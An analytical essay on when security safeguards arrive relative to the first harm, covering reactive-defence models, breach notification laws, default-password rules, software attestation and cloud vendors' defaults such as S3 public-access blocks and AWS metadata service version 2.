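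Barth and colleagues' algorithm tells the defender how to move the budget after each attack:

1. Give every edge that an attacker has used a weight.
2. Multiply an edge's weight whenever another attack uses it, with a larger multiplier for edges with smaller surfaces.
3. Divide the budget in proportion to the weights.

Suppose all surfaces are equal and each attack doubles the weight of the edge it hits. After three attacks on one edge and one on another, their weights are 8 and 2, so they receive 80% and 20% of the budget. In the actual algorithm, the multiplier shrinks as attacks accumulate. With ten known edges, each with a surface of 1, and 99 past attacks, the multiplier is about 1.21, so one more attack shifts little of the budget.

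This restraint keeps the defender from overreacting. In one of Barth and colleagues' examples, an attacker can profit from a web server, and more from the database behind it. The best fixed defence splits the budget evenly between them. A defender who moved the whole budget to the database after a theft would let the attacker take the web server at no cost.

The authors compare their algorithm with a proactive defender who knows the whole graph in advance but must choose one division of the budget and keep it. The algorithm's regret is the amount by which it leaves the attacker's average profit higher than the best fixed defence would. After T attacks, the regret is at most:

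B√(ln n / 2T) + B(ln n + r) / T

Here B is the budget, n is the number of edges, ln is the natural logarithm and r is the average of 1/w over all edges. The bound holds for any sequence of attacks, including irrational ones. The table gives the bound for ten edges with a budget of 1 and surfaces of 1.

| Attacks so far | Most the regret can be |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 |

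With these numbers, an attack costs at most 1 whatever the defence, so the regret can never exceed 1. The bound therefore becomes informative only at the sixth attack. After 10,000 attacks, the defender who started out knowing nothing does almost as well as the one who knew everything.

Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return, which is total reward divided by total cost, but that guarantee takes much longer to apply. If all ten edges start from the attacker's entry point, it takes about 78,000 attacks before their formula guarantees that the return is at most twice what the best fixed defence would allow. The algorithm may reach that level much sooner, since the formula gives a sufficient number of attacks and fewer may be enough.

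Reactive defense can also beat proactive defense when the proactive defender doesn't know which targets are valuable. Imagine a star-shaped graph in which ten edges lead from the entry point to ten targets, only one of which is worth anything. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one must spread a budget of 1 evenly across the edges, so each attack costs the attacker 0.1. With a reactive defender, the first attack costs nothing, but the defender then puts the whole budget on the edge that the attacker used, so every later attack costs 1. After two attacks, the reactive defender has imposed a total cost of 1, compared with 0.2 for the proactive defender. Barth and colleagues give the more familiar example of a vendor that finds five equally severe flaws in its product and may do better to concentrate on the one that attackers are using.

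However, the proactive defender in these comparisons can't respond to attacks. Barth and colleagues report that their results stay much the same if this defender may revise the plan a fixed number of times, but a real vendor that builds early can keep reacting for as long as its rivals do. In the star-shaped graph, a defender could spread the budget evenly at first and then follow the attacks. The first attack would cost the attacker 0.1 instead of nothing, and the defender would be no worse off later. The result is therefore a good argument against making a plan and never revising it, but a weaker one against planning ahead.

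### Whether a shipped product meets the conditions

Barth and colleagues attach two conditions to their result. No single attack can be catastrophic, because the defender has to survive to use what it has learned from the attack, and the defender must be able to reallocate its budget without penalty. They have in mind a company defending its own network, which can survive the theft of some credit card numbers and can reassign staff from firewall rules to database controls.

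A vendor that hosts a model API comes fairly close to meeting the budget condition, because it can move staff from one kind of abuse to another and change a filter for all its customers at once. But when a vendor maintains a protocol or an installed agent framework, and the danger lies in how the protocol grants permissions, reassigning engineers won't help until thousands of customers have changed software that depends on the old design. This is the retrofit multiple, k, which the theorem in effect assumes is about 1.

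Vendors often meet the condition about catastrophe only because the catastrophe happens to somebody else. A cloud host can survive an attack that bankrupts one of its customers and go on to protect the others, but the bankrupt customer has no later round of the game in which to benefit.

The model also requires the defender to see each attack and respond before the next one. A hosted service keeps logs, but the maintainers of a framework that runs on customers' machines may hear of an attack months later or not at all. Shared software lets one attacker hit many customers before the vendor can respond. Code Red infected most of its victims in less than a day. A defender in the model could have adjusted after every infection, but Microsoft had time for one or two responses at most, and with so few responses the bound offers little or no reassurance.

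The reactive defender in Barth and colleagues' model has the whole budget from the start and only decides how to allocate it. The model therefore doesn't describe a vendor that hires its first security engineer after a customer complains. The paper supports having a well-staffed team that watches for attacks and can move quickly, and Barth and colleagues recommend monitoring tools and a testing lab that lets a company roll out patches fast. The team, tools and lab all have to be in place before the first attack.

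### Deterrence and the 2026 model

The order of moves changes the answer when attackers can see a defence before deciding whether to attack. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (Wu and Amin, 2018) models a defender who protects several facilities and an attacker who can target one of them. If an attack costs the attacker 2 and success is worth 10, the defender has to make it fail at least 80% of the time to remove the incentive.

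In Wu and Amin's model, when protection is cheap enough, the defender does best by bringing every vulnerable facility up to its required level in advance, and the attacker then stays away. Above a certain cost, the defender leaves at least one facility below the required level, and an attack is certain. Partial preparation may still reduce the damage, but it does not deter the attacker. Wu and Amin assume that both sides know the value of every facility, whereas the defender in Barth and colleagues' model does not.

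*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies the same kind of game to AI systems. It begins with the time needed to find and fix every attack on a fixed list. Suppose the list has 1,000 attacks, and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one that remains. Then 991 rounds are enough to clear the list with 95% probability, provided that every repair works and later updates don't undo it. Both conditions are hard to meet in AI systems, because blocking one malicious prompt may leave its paraphrases effective, and further training can weaken earlier protections.

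Repairs clear the list much faster when each one covers a whole family of attacks. If each round tests one of the 1,000 attacks at random and each repair covers only that attack, clearing the list takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair covers a family, it takes about 29 rounds. Majumdar and Chavan also let the list grow, as it does when a model accepts longer conversations. Each attack then eventually gets a repair, but there may never be a time when every attack on the list has one. They note that learning from incidents can prevent a recurrence but does not guarantee that the first harm is prevented.

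The second part of their paper covers what a defender should pay for. The defender can buy faster discovery, which finds flaws before attackers do, or faster repair, which shortens a break-in after it has begun. The attacker sees both and decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up once the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of a break-in and falls as searching becomes more expensive.

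The table applies their formulas to five pairs of costs. It uses their illustrative values for everything else, including starting rates of 1 for both discovery and repair, a threshold of 4, and a defender's loss of 8 per unit of time that a break-in lasts.

| Cost of faster discovery | Cost of faster repair | Best investment | Chance of a break-in | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
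| 3 | 8 | Nothing extra | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 8 | Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | Repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 2 | Enough to deter attack | 0% | 0 |

Waiting is sound in the first row, and relying on repair in the third. Repair is especially valuable when attacks are cheap. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's experiments, where the attacker's search costs fall to an eighth of their usual level, the defender does best by spending all its extra money on repair. Its total cost is 4.10, compared with 6.57 for a defender who can buy only discovery, and its expected time compromised is 0.30 rather than 0.79. The numbers are not calibrated to real attacks, so they show which investments can be rational but not how often each one is.

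The defender in this model bears the whole loss. If it bears only a tenth, its best choice under the same formulas is to spend nothing extra in any of the five rows, and the chance of a break-in stays at 50%, even in rows where a defender bearing the full loss would have deterred the attacker. At the costs in the fourth row, a vendor starts to invest only when it bears more than a third of the loss, and it spends first on faster repair, which does nothing until a break-in has begun.

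## Breach laws and purchasing rules from 2002 to 2026

A vendor that bears a tenth of the loss has little reason to prevent it, but a law can increase the vendor's share. Laws that require organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data work partly in this way. Schneier argues in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that they force companies to face the true cost of a breach.

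Regulators can make such a demand before a breach happens. Each law's enactment date and the date its duties start show whether they waited for one. The regulator makes the demand at enactment. The start of duties resembles a default date, because new products and practices must comply from then on.

### California's payroll breach and the first notification law

Joseph Simitian, a first-term member of the California Assembly in 2002, told the story of the first breach notification law in a talk printed in Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009). In February 2002 he was about to introduce a modest bill on websites' privacy policies. Less than 48 hours before the deadline, he asked two privacy lawyers whether he should add anything. One of them, Deirdre Mulligan, suggested a duty to notify people after a breach. Simitian had already dropped that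 idea as too ambitious, and the other lawyer thought it might at least be something to give away in negotiations, but Simitian added it to the bill. The 80-member Assembly passed the bill with 41 votes, the minimum needed.

On 5 April 2002 intruders broke into a state payroll database that held the names and Social Security numbers of about 265,000 state employees, including all 120 members of the legislature. The state discovered the breach on 7 May and told the employees on 21 May. In the meantime, according to testimony in the state Senate, people in Germany tried to get into one worker's bank accounts, and somebody tried to change the address on another's credit card.

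Simitian and Senator Steve Peace moved the notice requirement into two identical bills, and almost all opposition ended. The Assembly gave final approval to Simitian's version on 31 August with no votes against. The governor approved Peace's version, the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), on 25 September, and the duties took effect on 1 July 2003.

Simitian had proposed the safeguard before this breach, but had only narrowly got it through one chamber. It passed easily once the legislators were victims themselves. Microsoft's security advocates had a similar experience with the worms of 2001. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had been tracking identity theft since 1997, so April 2002 is a generously late date for the first harm.

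Passing the law required some concessions. The law generally exempted encrypted data, and Simitian delayed its start by six months so that organisations could prepare. It also set no fixed deadline for notifying people until January 2026, when California added one of 30 days, according to Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026).

California had the only such law until 2005. Early that year ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data to businesses, disclosed that criminals had obtained records from it. It wrote first to Californians, the only people it was legally required to tell. The number of people affected nationwide eventually reached about 163,000. Laws took effect in eight more states in 2005 and another 19 in 2006, so more than half the states had one within two years of the disclosure. All 50 had one by 2018. Congress had been considering national bills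 since 2005, as *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan, 2009) recounts, but had passed only rules for particular sectors.

### Effects on identity theft

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) tested these laws by counting identity thefts rather than breaches, because the laws raise the breach count by requiring reports from companies that used to keep quiet. It used the identity theft complaints that consumers in each state made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped into six-month periods, which gave 800 observations. Since states adopted their laws at different times, the study could compare the change in complaints after a state adopted a law with the change over the same months in states without one. It adjusted for income, unemployment, population, complaints about other kinds of fraud, and two kinds of credit law.

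The comparison would be misleading if states had passed these laws because identity theft was rising sharply, but the researchers found no sign of this. States with more identity theft did not adopt laws sooner, and their bills did not move through the legislature faster. States often copy one another's laws, and the timing of each law seems to have depended more on legislative calendars than on local harm. Half of the bills took more than nine months from filing to taking effect, and the slowest took 30 months.

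Romanosky and colleagues estimated in their published paper that breach laws reduced reported identity theft by 6.1%. A draft of the paper had put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%, and valued it at about $87 million a year. Their earlier analysis, which used data only up to 2007, had found a 2% reduction. The draft's estimate fell to 4.1% and was only marginally significant when they measured identity theft by complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total complaints. Stricter laws did not reduce reported identity theft more than lenient ones.

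Consumer complaints are an imperfect record of crime because many victims never complain. A breach notice may also prompt some people to report a theft they would otherwise have ignored, which would hide part of a law's benefit. The researchers tried to correct for this with a count of newspaper articles about identity theft, and their result held.

Another difficulty is that most identity theft doesn't come from breaches. The researchers describe their figure as a fall in thefts caused by breaches, but they measured all reported identity theft. If breaches cause 30% of it, the highest share in the draft, a 5.7% overall fall would require a 19% fall in thefts from breaches. That is a lot to expect from breach notices, since 44% of identity-theft victims in one survey had ignored them, and fewer than 10% of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach accepted the company's offer of free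 credit monitoring.

Kesari reached a similar overall figure using more years of FTC data and a different method. He compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of states without one, choosing the weights so that the mix matched the state's record before the law. He also estimated the effects of provisions that only some states have.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
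|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| Notice when thieves take encrypted data along with its key | −11.5% |
| Right of individuals to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

Kesari estimated the effect of each provision separately, but a state may change several at once, so some of the effect he attributes to one provision may come from another. His method also works best with many years of data before each law, and the FTC record is short.

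A less encouraging study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023), found that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed laws. That result is hard to interpret because reporting rose, but the study also found no fall in the misuse of stolen data over the longer term, which the rise in reporting explains less easily.

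Rahul Telang, who co-wrote the 2011 study, has since questioned the reasoning behind the laws, which is that companies will invest in security if they see customers desert others after a breach. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) looked for such a loss of customers at the hardware chain Home Depot, which acknowledged the theft of 56 million card numbers in September 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of its rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not, because customers can leave only if they have somewhere else to shop. They found no fall in sales or visits over the following weeks. The sales figures were too noisy to rule out a 10% drop, but the visit figures were more precise, and a drop of that size would probably have been visible in them.

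Companies do pay some of the cost of a breach. The draft by Romanosky and colleagues reports that ChoicePoint's breach cost it $26 million in fines and fees, or about $160 for each person affected. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million for a breach of more than 47 million records, or less than $4 a record. A year later, its quarterly profit was up 47%.

The basic laws probably reduced reported identity theft by about 5%, though the evidence conflicts. The first of them took effect 15 months after the payroll breach. Even in a state that already has such a law, it protects a victim only after the notice arrives, unless the prospect of having to send one has made the company more careful.

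### Mirai and factory passwords

Mirai was malicious software that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. It scanned the internet for them and tried about 60 factory-set username and password combinations, which many owners had never changed. Its operators used the hijacked devices to flood targets with traffic. In September 2016 they forced security reporter Brian Krebs's website offline. In October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other services unreachable for hours.

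The owner of a hijacked camera might never notice, so neither buyers nor manufacturers had much reason to pay for a fix. A cheap and familiar fix was to give every device its own password or make the owner choose one before first use. California required one or the other in SB 327, which the governor signed in September 2018 and took effect in January 2020. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act became law in December 2022 and has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024.

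The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader and covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are using, and the main security requirements apply from December 2027 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Before September 2026, companies disclosed flaws mainly through voluntary efforts (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The EU platform for these reports opened on the day the reporting duty began (cyberresilienceact.eu, *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting*, 2026).

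Manufacturers must therefore report attacks for 15 months before they have to design products that resist them. This sequence helps regulators learn which flaws attackers use, but buyers don't benefit until someone has attacked one of the products.

None of these rules requires anyone to replace an old device, so older cameras will remain uncovered until their owners replace them. But the first rule, California's, may protect people far outside the state, because a manufacturer is unlikely to design a separate camera for California. Simitian had hoped the notification law would have a similar effect, since a company would find it awkward to warn only its Californian customers.

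### SolarWinds and the signed form

SolarWinds sold network-management software to companies and government agencies. Attackers broke into the system it used to build the software and hid a back door in official updates, which customers then installed. Investigators uncovered the attack in December 2020, after US agencies had been exposed for about nine months.

President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, under which agencies were to buy software from vendors that followed secure development practices. In September 2022 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to collect a signed statement, or attestation, from each vendor. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates the approval of a standard form to March 2024, and agencies began collecting it that summer.

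Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, Biden ordered officials to write the attestation requirement into the federal purchasing regulations, but the Trump administration withdrew that instruction, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts. On 23 January 2026, OMB cancelled the requirement. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB as calling the process "unproven and burdensome" and saying that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form or ask for a list of a program's components, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

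Steve Lipner, who helped run Microsoft's halt in 2002 and now directs the industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden. He writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements. His main complaint is that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. A small vendor without such a programme might have found it harder. The form had existed for less than two years when it was called "unproven", which was too short a time to prove much either way.

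The table gives each lag in calendar months from the first harm. The SolarWinds lag instead starts when the exposure began, and includes nine months before any regulator could have known about it.

| First harm | Rule | Enacted | Duties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll breach, April 2002 | California SB 1386 | September 2002 (5) | July 2003 (15) |
| Mirai, September 2016 | California SB 327 | September 2018 (24) | January 2020 (40) |
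| Mirai, September 2016 | UK product security act | December 2022 (75) | April 2024 (91) |
| Mirai, September 2016 | EU Cyber Resilience Act | December 2024 (99) | Reporting September 2026 (120); main duties December 2027 (135) |
| SolarWinds, March 2020 | Executive Order 14028 and attestations | May 2021 (14) | June 2024 (51) |

These chains start from famous incidents, so every rule in them necessarily followed the harm. The length of the delays is more informative. The quickest law took 15 months to bind anyone, even though the legislators already had a bill and a personal grievance. The broadest law will take more than eleven years to do so.

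A rule that arrives late for one attack can still be in place before others. The Cyber Resilience Act will apply to kinds of product that don't exist yet, so a manufacturer that introduces one in 2029 will have to secure it before anyone has attacked it. Measuring the Act's delay only from Mirai leaves out this benefit, and nobody can predict when it will come.

### Pledges, guides and a bank's letter

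Customers can ask for safeguards without waiting for a legislature, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has tried to organise buyers to do so. In May 2024 CISA announced that 68 software makers had signed its Secure by Design pledge, promising to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords. That August CISA and the FBI published the Secure by Demand guide, which suggests questions for buyers to ask vendors before signing a contract and security terms to include in it.

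The pledge is not binding, and ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* found it unclear whether companies could pick which goals to pursue. After six months, 248 companies had signed. Jack Cable, who helped lead the project, said in The Record's interview *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that perhaps 15 had published concrete evidence of progress. Signers had a year to show progress and none had reached that deadline, so the low count does not mean the rest had failed. Cable credited the signers with real changes, including a new requirement at the firewall maker Fortinet that customers receive security updates automatically. CISA did not plan to remove companies that fell short because it expected the missing reports to embarrass them.

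By June 2026 the number of signatories to the CISA pledge had grown to 367 organisations, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026) described the agency in October as still recovering from major workforce cuts. *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had persuaded many of the companies to sign, had started their own software safety organisation outside government. CISA therefore has fewer people to follow up with the signatories.

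In April 2025 Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). He told software companies to give security at least the same priority as new products. He asked for secure default settings and for continuous evidence that protections work, in place of annual compliance checks. He wrote that competition had led suppliers to rush out features, and he urged other customers to refuse risky connections between outside services and their internal systems until suppliers offered something better.

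Opet wrote in the letter that the bank's suppliers had suffered a number of security incidents over the previous three years, and that the bank had cut some of them off from its systems. He also described a growing danger, using the example of an AI service that reads a company's email to organise calendars. The service stores a token that proves it has permission. A thief who stole such tokens could read the same email, and Opet warned that the spread of AI agents would amplify risks of this kind. Four months later, thieves stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat product, and used them to copy customer records from hundreds of companies' accounts with the software provider Salesforce.

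The request came before that theft, but four months was probably too short for suppliers to redesign how their products connect. The bank can also put pressure on suppliers in ways that most customers can't. It sets minimum security requirements for its suppliers, which it revised in December 2025 (JPMorganChase, *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements*, 2025).

Expert buyers seem to ask earlier than ordinary ones, who often don't ask at all. Home Depot's customers kept shopping there after thieves had taken their card numbers. Kesari's estimates are consistent with this pattern, as notifying a regulator or a credit agency was associated with a larger fall in identity theft than notifying consumers alone. He attributes the difference to the greater resources of regulators and credit agencies, though he cannot separate the possible mechanisms.

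Experts still seldom act early enough to prevent the first harm. The US military asked for secure systems in the 1980s without a disaster to prompt it, but the US government demanded attestations only after SolarWinds, and even Opet wrote only after three years of incidents at the bank's suppliers. Buyers seem to learn from being attacked what to worry about next, and experts can apply that lesson to products that have not failed yet.

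### What regulators learn by waiting

The best argument for late rules is that regulators know by then what works. California's legislators could not have known in 2002 which details of a notification law would matter. By 2009, when Simitian wanted to require clearer letters and a duplicate notice to the state, he could point to nearly a dozen states that already set standards for the letters. Kesari's estimates suggest that requiring notice to a regulator was a valuable addition and that requiring notice of low-risk breaches was a mistake. A detailed national law in 2002 might have imposed the wrong requirements.

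However, the states learned this from laws already in force. If California had waited for better evidence, the other states would have had less to learn from. Their experience supports starting with a simple rule and revising it, although California revised its own very slowly, adding a 30-day deadline only in 2026.

Most of the delay after Mirai and SolarWinds was spent on drafting, negotiation and grace periods. Ignorance was even less of a factor here. Engineers knew long before 2016 that devices should not share a password. The US standards agency NIST published the practices that the attestations are based on in April 2020, eight months before anyone discovered the SolarWinds attack, and Microsoft had been using many of them since 2004.

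The Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers three years from its entry into force to redesign their products. A shorter period would have raised the cost of compliance or pushed some products off the market. But manufacturers need that long partly because the law came late. A password rule adopted before cheap connected cameras became common would have left manufacturers with few designs to change.

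## Cloud defaults from 2006 to 2026

Cloud hosts, unlike camera makers, can switch on a safeguard for every customer at once, and many AI products now run on their machines. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which is based on customers of the company's monitoring software, reports that 21% of organisations used AWS's hosted AI services in September 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. Growth was similar at Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure.

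### Storage buckets left open

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched its storage service, S3, in 2006. Customers keep their files in containers called buckets. A new bucket has always been private, but its owner can open it with an access control list, which can cover the bucket or a single file, or with a policy, a set of rules for the bucket. Some owners need to do this because they publish a website's pictures from the bucket.

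Others opened buckets by mistake. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) attributes this to the complexity of the permission rules. After repeated "access denied" messages, a team may grant access to everybody to keep working.

The security company Rapid7 (2018) dates its first article on open buckets to 2013. *Amazon Announces a Security Change That May Help Companies Using AWS* (Fleishman, 2018) lists some of the exposures that followed. Deep Root Analytics exposed personal data on 198 million American voters, and the consulting firm Accenture left four buckets open, exposing files that included 40,000 unencrypted passwords. The article also includes Uber's 2016 breach, which exposed data on 57 million people, but the intruders used stolen credentials, so closing public buckets would not have stopped them.

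The date of first harm is hard to establish, because TechTarget found it unclear how many of the exposures had led to crimes. The date used below is June 2017, when a researcher found the Deep Root files. The first harm may have occurred earlier, because Tafani-Dereeper (2025) writes in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that breaches involving public cloud storage go back more than 15 years.

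AWS started with warnings. In November 2017, it labeled public buckets and moved them to the top of the owner's list, but according to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*, the warnings didn't seem to work.

A year later AWS released a free control, described in its *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. It has four settings, two for access control lists and two for policies. In each pair, one setting rejects new grants of public access and the other cancels the effect of existing ones. An administrator can turn on all four for a whole account, so that no data is exposed if a colleague later opens a bucket by mistake.

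The control became the default in two stages. From November 2018, buckets created by hand on AWS's website had all four settings on. Buckets created by programs did not get them until April 2023, 53 months later. According to AWS (2023), that change began on 5 April and reached every region by 28 April, so the rollout took about three weeks. It did not change existing buckets.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that the control covered 79% of its customers' buckets, up from 73% in 2023. The 2023 figure came months after the second default date, so many of the covered buckets had probably received the control earlier, from their owners or through the website. The share of buckets effectively public barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. Many of those may be public on purpose, but a default for new buckets doesn't close existing ones that are public by mistake.

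Azure's figures changed more. Microsoft began blocking public access on new Azure storage accounts in November 2023, and the share of public containers fell from 5% to 2.6% in about a year. But Tafani-Dereeper reports that adoption of such blocks was levelling off in 2025, and that open storage was still leaking medical and financial records.

### How a web application gives away credentials

AWS also rents out virtual machines, called EC2 instances. A program on an instance often needs credentials to read the customer's stored files. Programmers used to write passwords into the code, where thieves could find them. The instance metadata service solved this problem by providing temporary credentials at a network address that only software on the instance can reach.

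An attacker outside the instance can still get the credentials by tricking software inside it, an attack known as server-side request forgery:

1. A company runs a web application on an instance that has permission to read its customer files.
2. The application fetches web addresses that visitors supply, perhaps to show a preview of a picture.
3. The attacker supplies the address of the metadata service.
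4. The request comes from inside the instance, so the service replies with the credentials.
5. The application passes the reply to the attacker, who can use the credentials from another computer until they expire.

Version 2 of the service requires a secret session token before it provides credentials. Software must first request the token with PUT, a less common type of request, and then attach it to each later request. An attacker can usually trick an application into fetching an address but not into sending a PUT request or attaching a token, so the attacker doesn't get the credentials.

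Version 2 also does not issue a token if the request carries the header that relay servers normally add. By default, the packet containing the token expires at the first network hop beyond the instance. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that requiring both the PUT request and the token stops the vast majority of the real request-forgery flaws it analysed.

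### The warnings before Capital One

Riancho demonstrated the attack in *Pivoting in Amazon Clouds* (2014) and released a tool that automated it. He wanted AWS to deliver credentials more securely but still considered the service safer than writing passwords into code.

In October 2016 a developer of the FreeBSD operating system published *EC2's most dangerous feature*, a blog post that proposed another way to deliver credentials. The developer expected customers to remain exposed for years even if AWS started on a fix immediately, because so much software relied on the existing method.

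AWS also received a direct request in 2018, when a security expert recommended that it adopt defences like those of its competitors. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren pushes for Senate investigation of Amazon over Capital One hack* identifies the expert as the consultant Scott Piper. Google had made such protection mandatory in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*.

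In 2019 an intruder used request forgery against a misconfigured firewall that the bank Capital One ran on AWS. Threatpost dates the access to between 19 March and 17 July. The intruder took data on about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada, mostly from credit-card applications. The bank disclosed the theft in July, and AWS released version 2 of its instance metadata service in November. Four months is quick for a change of this kind, so AWS's engineers may have started before the breach.

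### From an option to half the machines

AWS left version 1 enabled alongside version 2. An instance that accepts both is still open to the attack, because the attacker can use version 1. Customers were protected only if they required version 2. In September 2022, almost three years after version 2's release, Datadog found that 93% of instances did not require it.

The share of instances that required version 2 was 21% in 2023, according to Datadog Security Labs, then 32% in September 2024 and about half in 2025. Datadog credits both wider awareness and new defaults, which AWS introduced in stages:

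- In March 2023 AWS released a new version of its own Linux system that required version 2.
- From November 2023 instances launched through the quick-start option on its website required it too.
- In March 2024 AWS (2024) announced an opt-in setting that makes version 2 compulsory for all new instances in a customer's account, one region at a time.
- From mid-2024 newly released types of instance were to require version 2 by default, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023).

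AWS's defaults still leave gaps. An instance accepts both versions of the metadata service if nobody has set a preference at launch, for the account, or in the software image it starts from, according to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*.

In Datadog's 2024 data, 42% of instances launched in the previous two weeks required version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Coverage therefore grew partly as customers replaced old machines. The average organisation required version 2 on 47% of its instances, but only 32% of all instances required it, which means that organisations with many instances tended to protect a smaller share of them.

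All these figures come from Datadog's customers. The sample grew from about 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands in later years, so some of the increase in the rates may reflect a change in who was sampled. Datadog considers its customers varied enough to represent AWS users in general. But companies that pay for monitoring are probably more careful than most, so the true rates are probably lower.

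### Snowflake's logins and Microsoft's logs

Snowflake hosts databases that companies use for analysis and, increasingly, for AI. For years before 2024 it offered multi-factor authentication, a second login step such as approving a prompt on a phone, but each user had to sign up for it and a customer's administrators could not require it.

In April 2024 thieves began logging in to Snowflake customers' accounts with passwords that malware had stolen from other computers, in some cases years earlier. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified roughly 165 customers that they might be affected. From AT&T the thieves took call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. In July Snowflake let administrators require a second login step, and in October it began requiring that step by default for people, but not programs, in new accounts. In December it announced a plan to phase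 out password-only logins in existing accounts.

Microsoft's safeguard was a detection log that showed when somebody had opened a customer's email messages, but Microsoft supplied it only with a premium licence. Members of Congress questioned the company's charges for logs in early 2021, after the SolarWinds attack.

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. The State Department noticed the intrusion in June because it had paid for the premium log. In July, after discussions with CISA, Microsoft promised to provide more logs at no extra charge. Microsoft extended these logs to all federal agencies in February 2024.

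The table gives the dates for all four safeguards and, in brackets, the lag in months from the first harm. For the logs, the hazard is that intruders read email without anyone noticing.

| Date | S3 public-access block | EC2 metadata version 2 | Snowflake second login step | Microsoft email logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 2013 | 2014 | Long before 2024 | December 2020 |
| First harm | June 2017 (exposure, theft unproven) | March 2019 | April 2024 | May 2023 |
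| Availability | November 2018 (17) | November 2019 (8) | Years before the thefts (a lead); administrators could require it from July 2024 (3) | By early 2021 at extra cost (a lead of about two years) |
| Default | November 2018 on the website (17); April 2023 for all new buckets (70) | In stages from March 2023 (48) | October 2024 for people in new accounts (6) | February 2024 for federal agencies (9) |
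| Coverage | By November 2023 (at most 77) | About October 2025 (79) | Not documented | Not documented |

Two of the four safeguards were available before the first harm, but none was on by default by then. The thefts from Snowflake's customers and the intrusion at Microsoft both happened when a working safeguard existed but had to be turned on or paid for.

Two of the vendors also received early requests but didn't change their defaults until after the harm, so an early request doesn't guarantee that a safeguard arrives in time. Piper wrote to AWS months before the Capital One theft, and Congress questioned Microsoft's charges two years before the email intrusion. A lone consultant's request puts little commercial pressure on a vendor, and even a legislature's questions cost it nothing unless a law or a lost contract follows.

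### The case for shared responsibility

Cloud hosts reply that security is a shared responsibility. The host protects its buildings, hardware and underlying software, and the customer protects whatever it puts on them. This division is reasonable because only the customer knows which files should be public and which programs need to read them. AWS cannot easily tell a bucket of website pictures from a bucket of voter records that somebody made public by accident.

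AWS made this argument about Capital One. In a letter to Wyden quoted by CRN, its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that request forgery "was not the primary factor". He blamed the bank's misconfigured firewall and said the bank had probably set broader permissions than it intended. He said he knew of no other noteworthy thefts from AWS customers by this method. When the two senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, an AWS spokesperson called their letter baseless and said the intruder could have used other methods.

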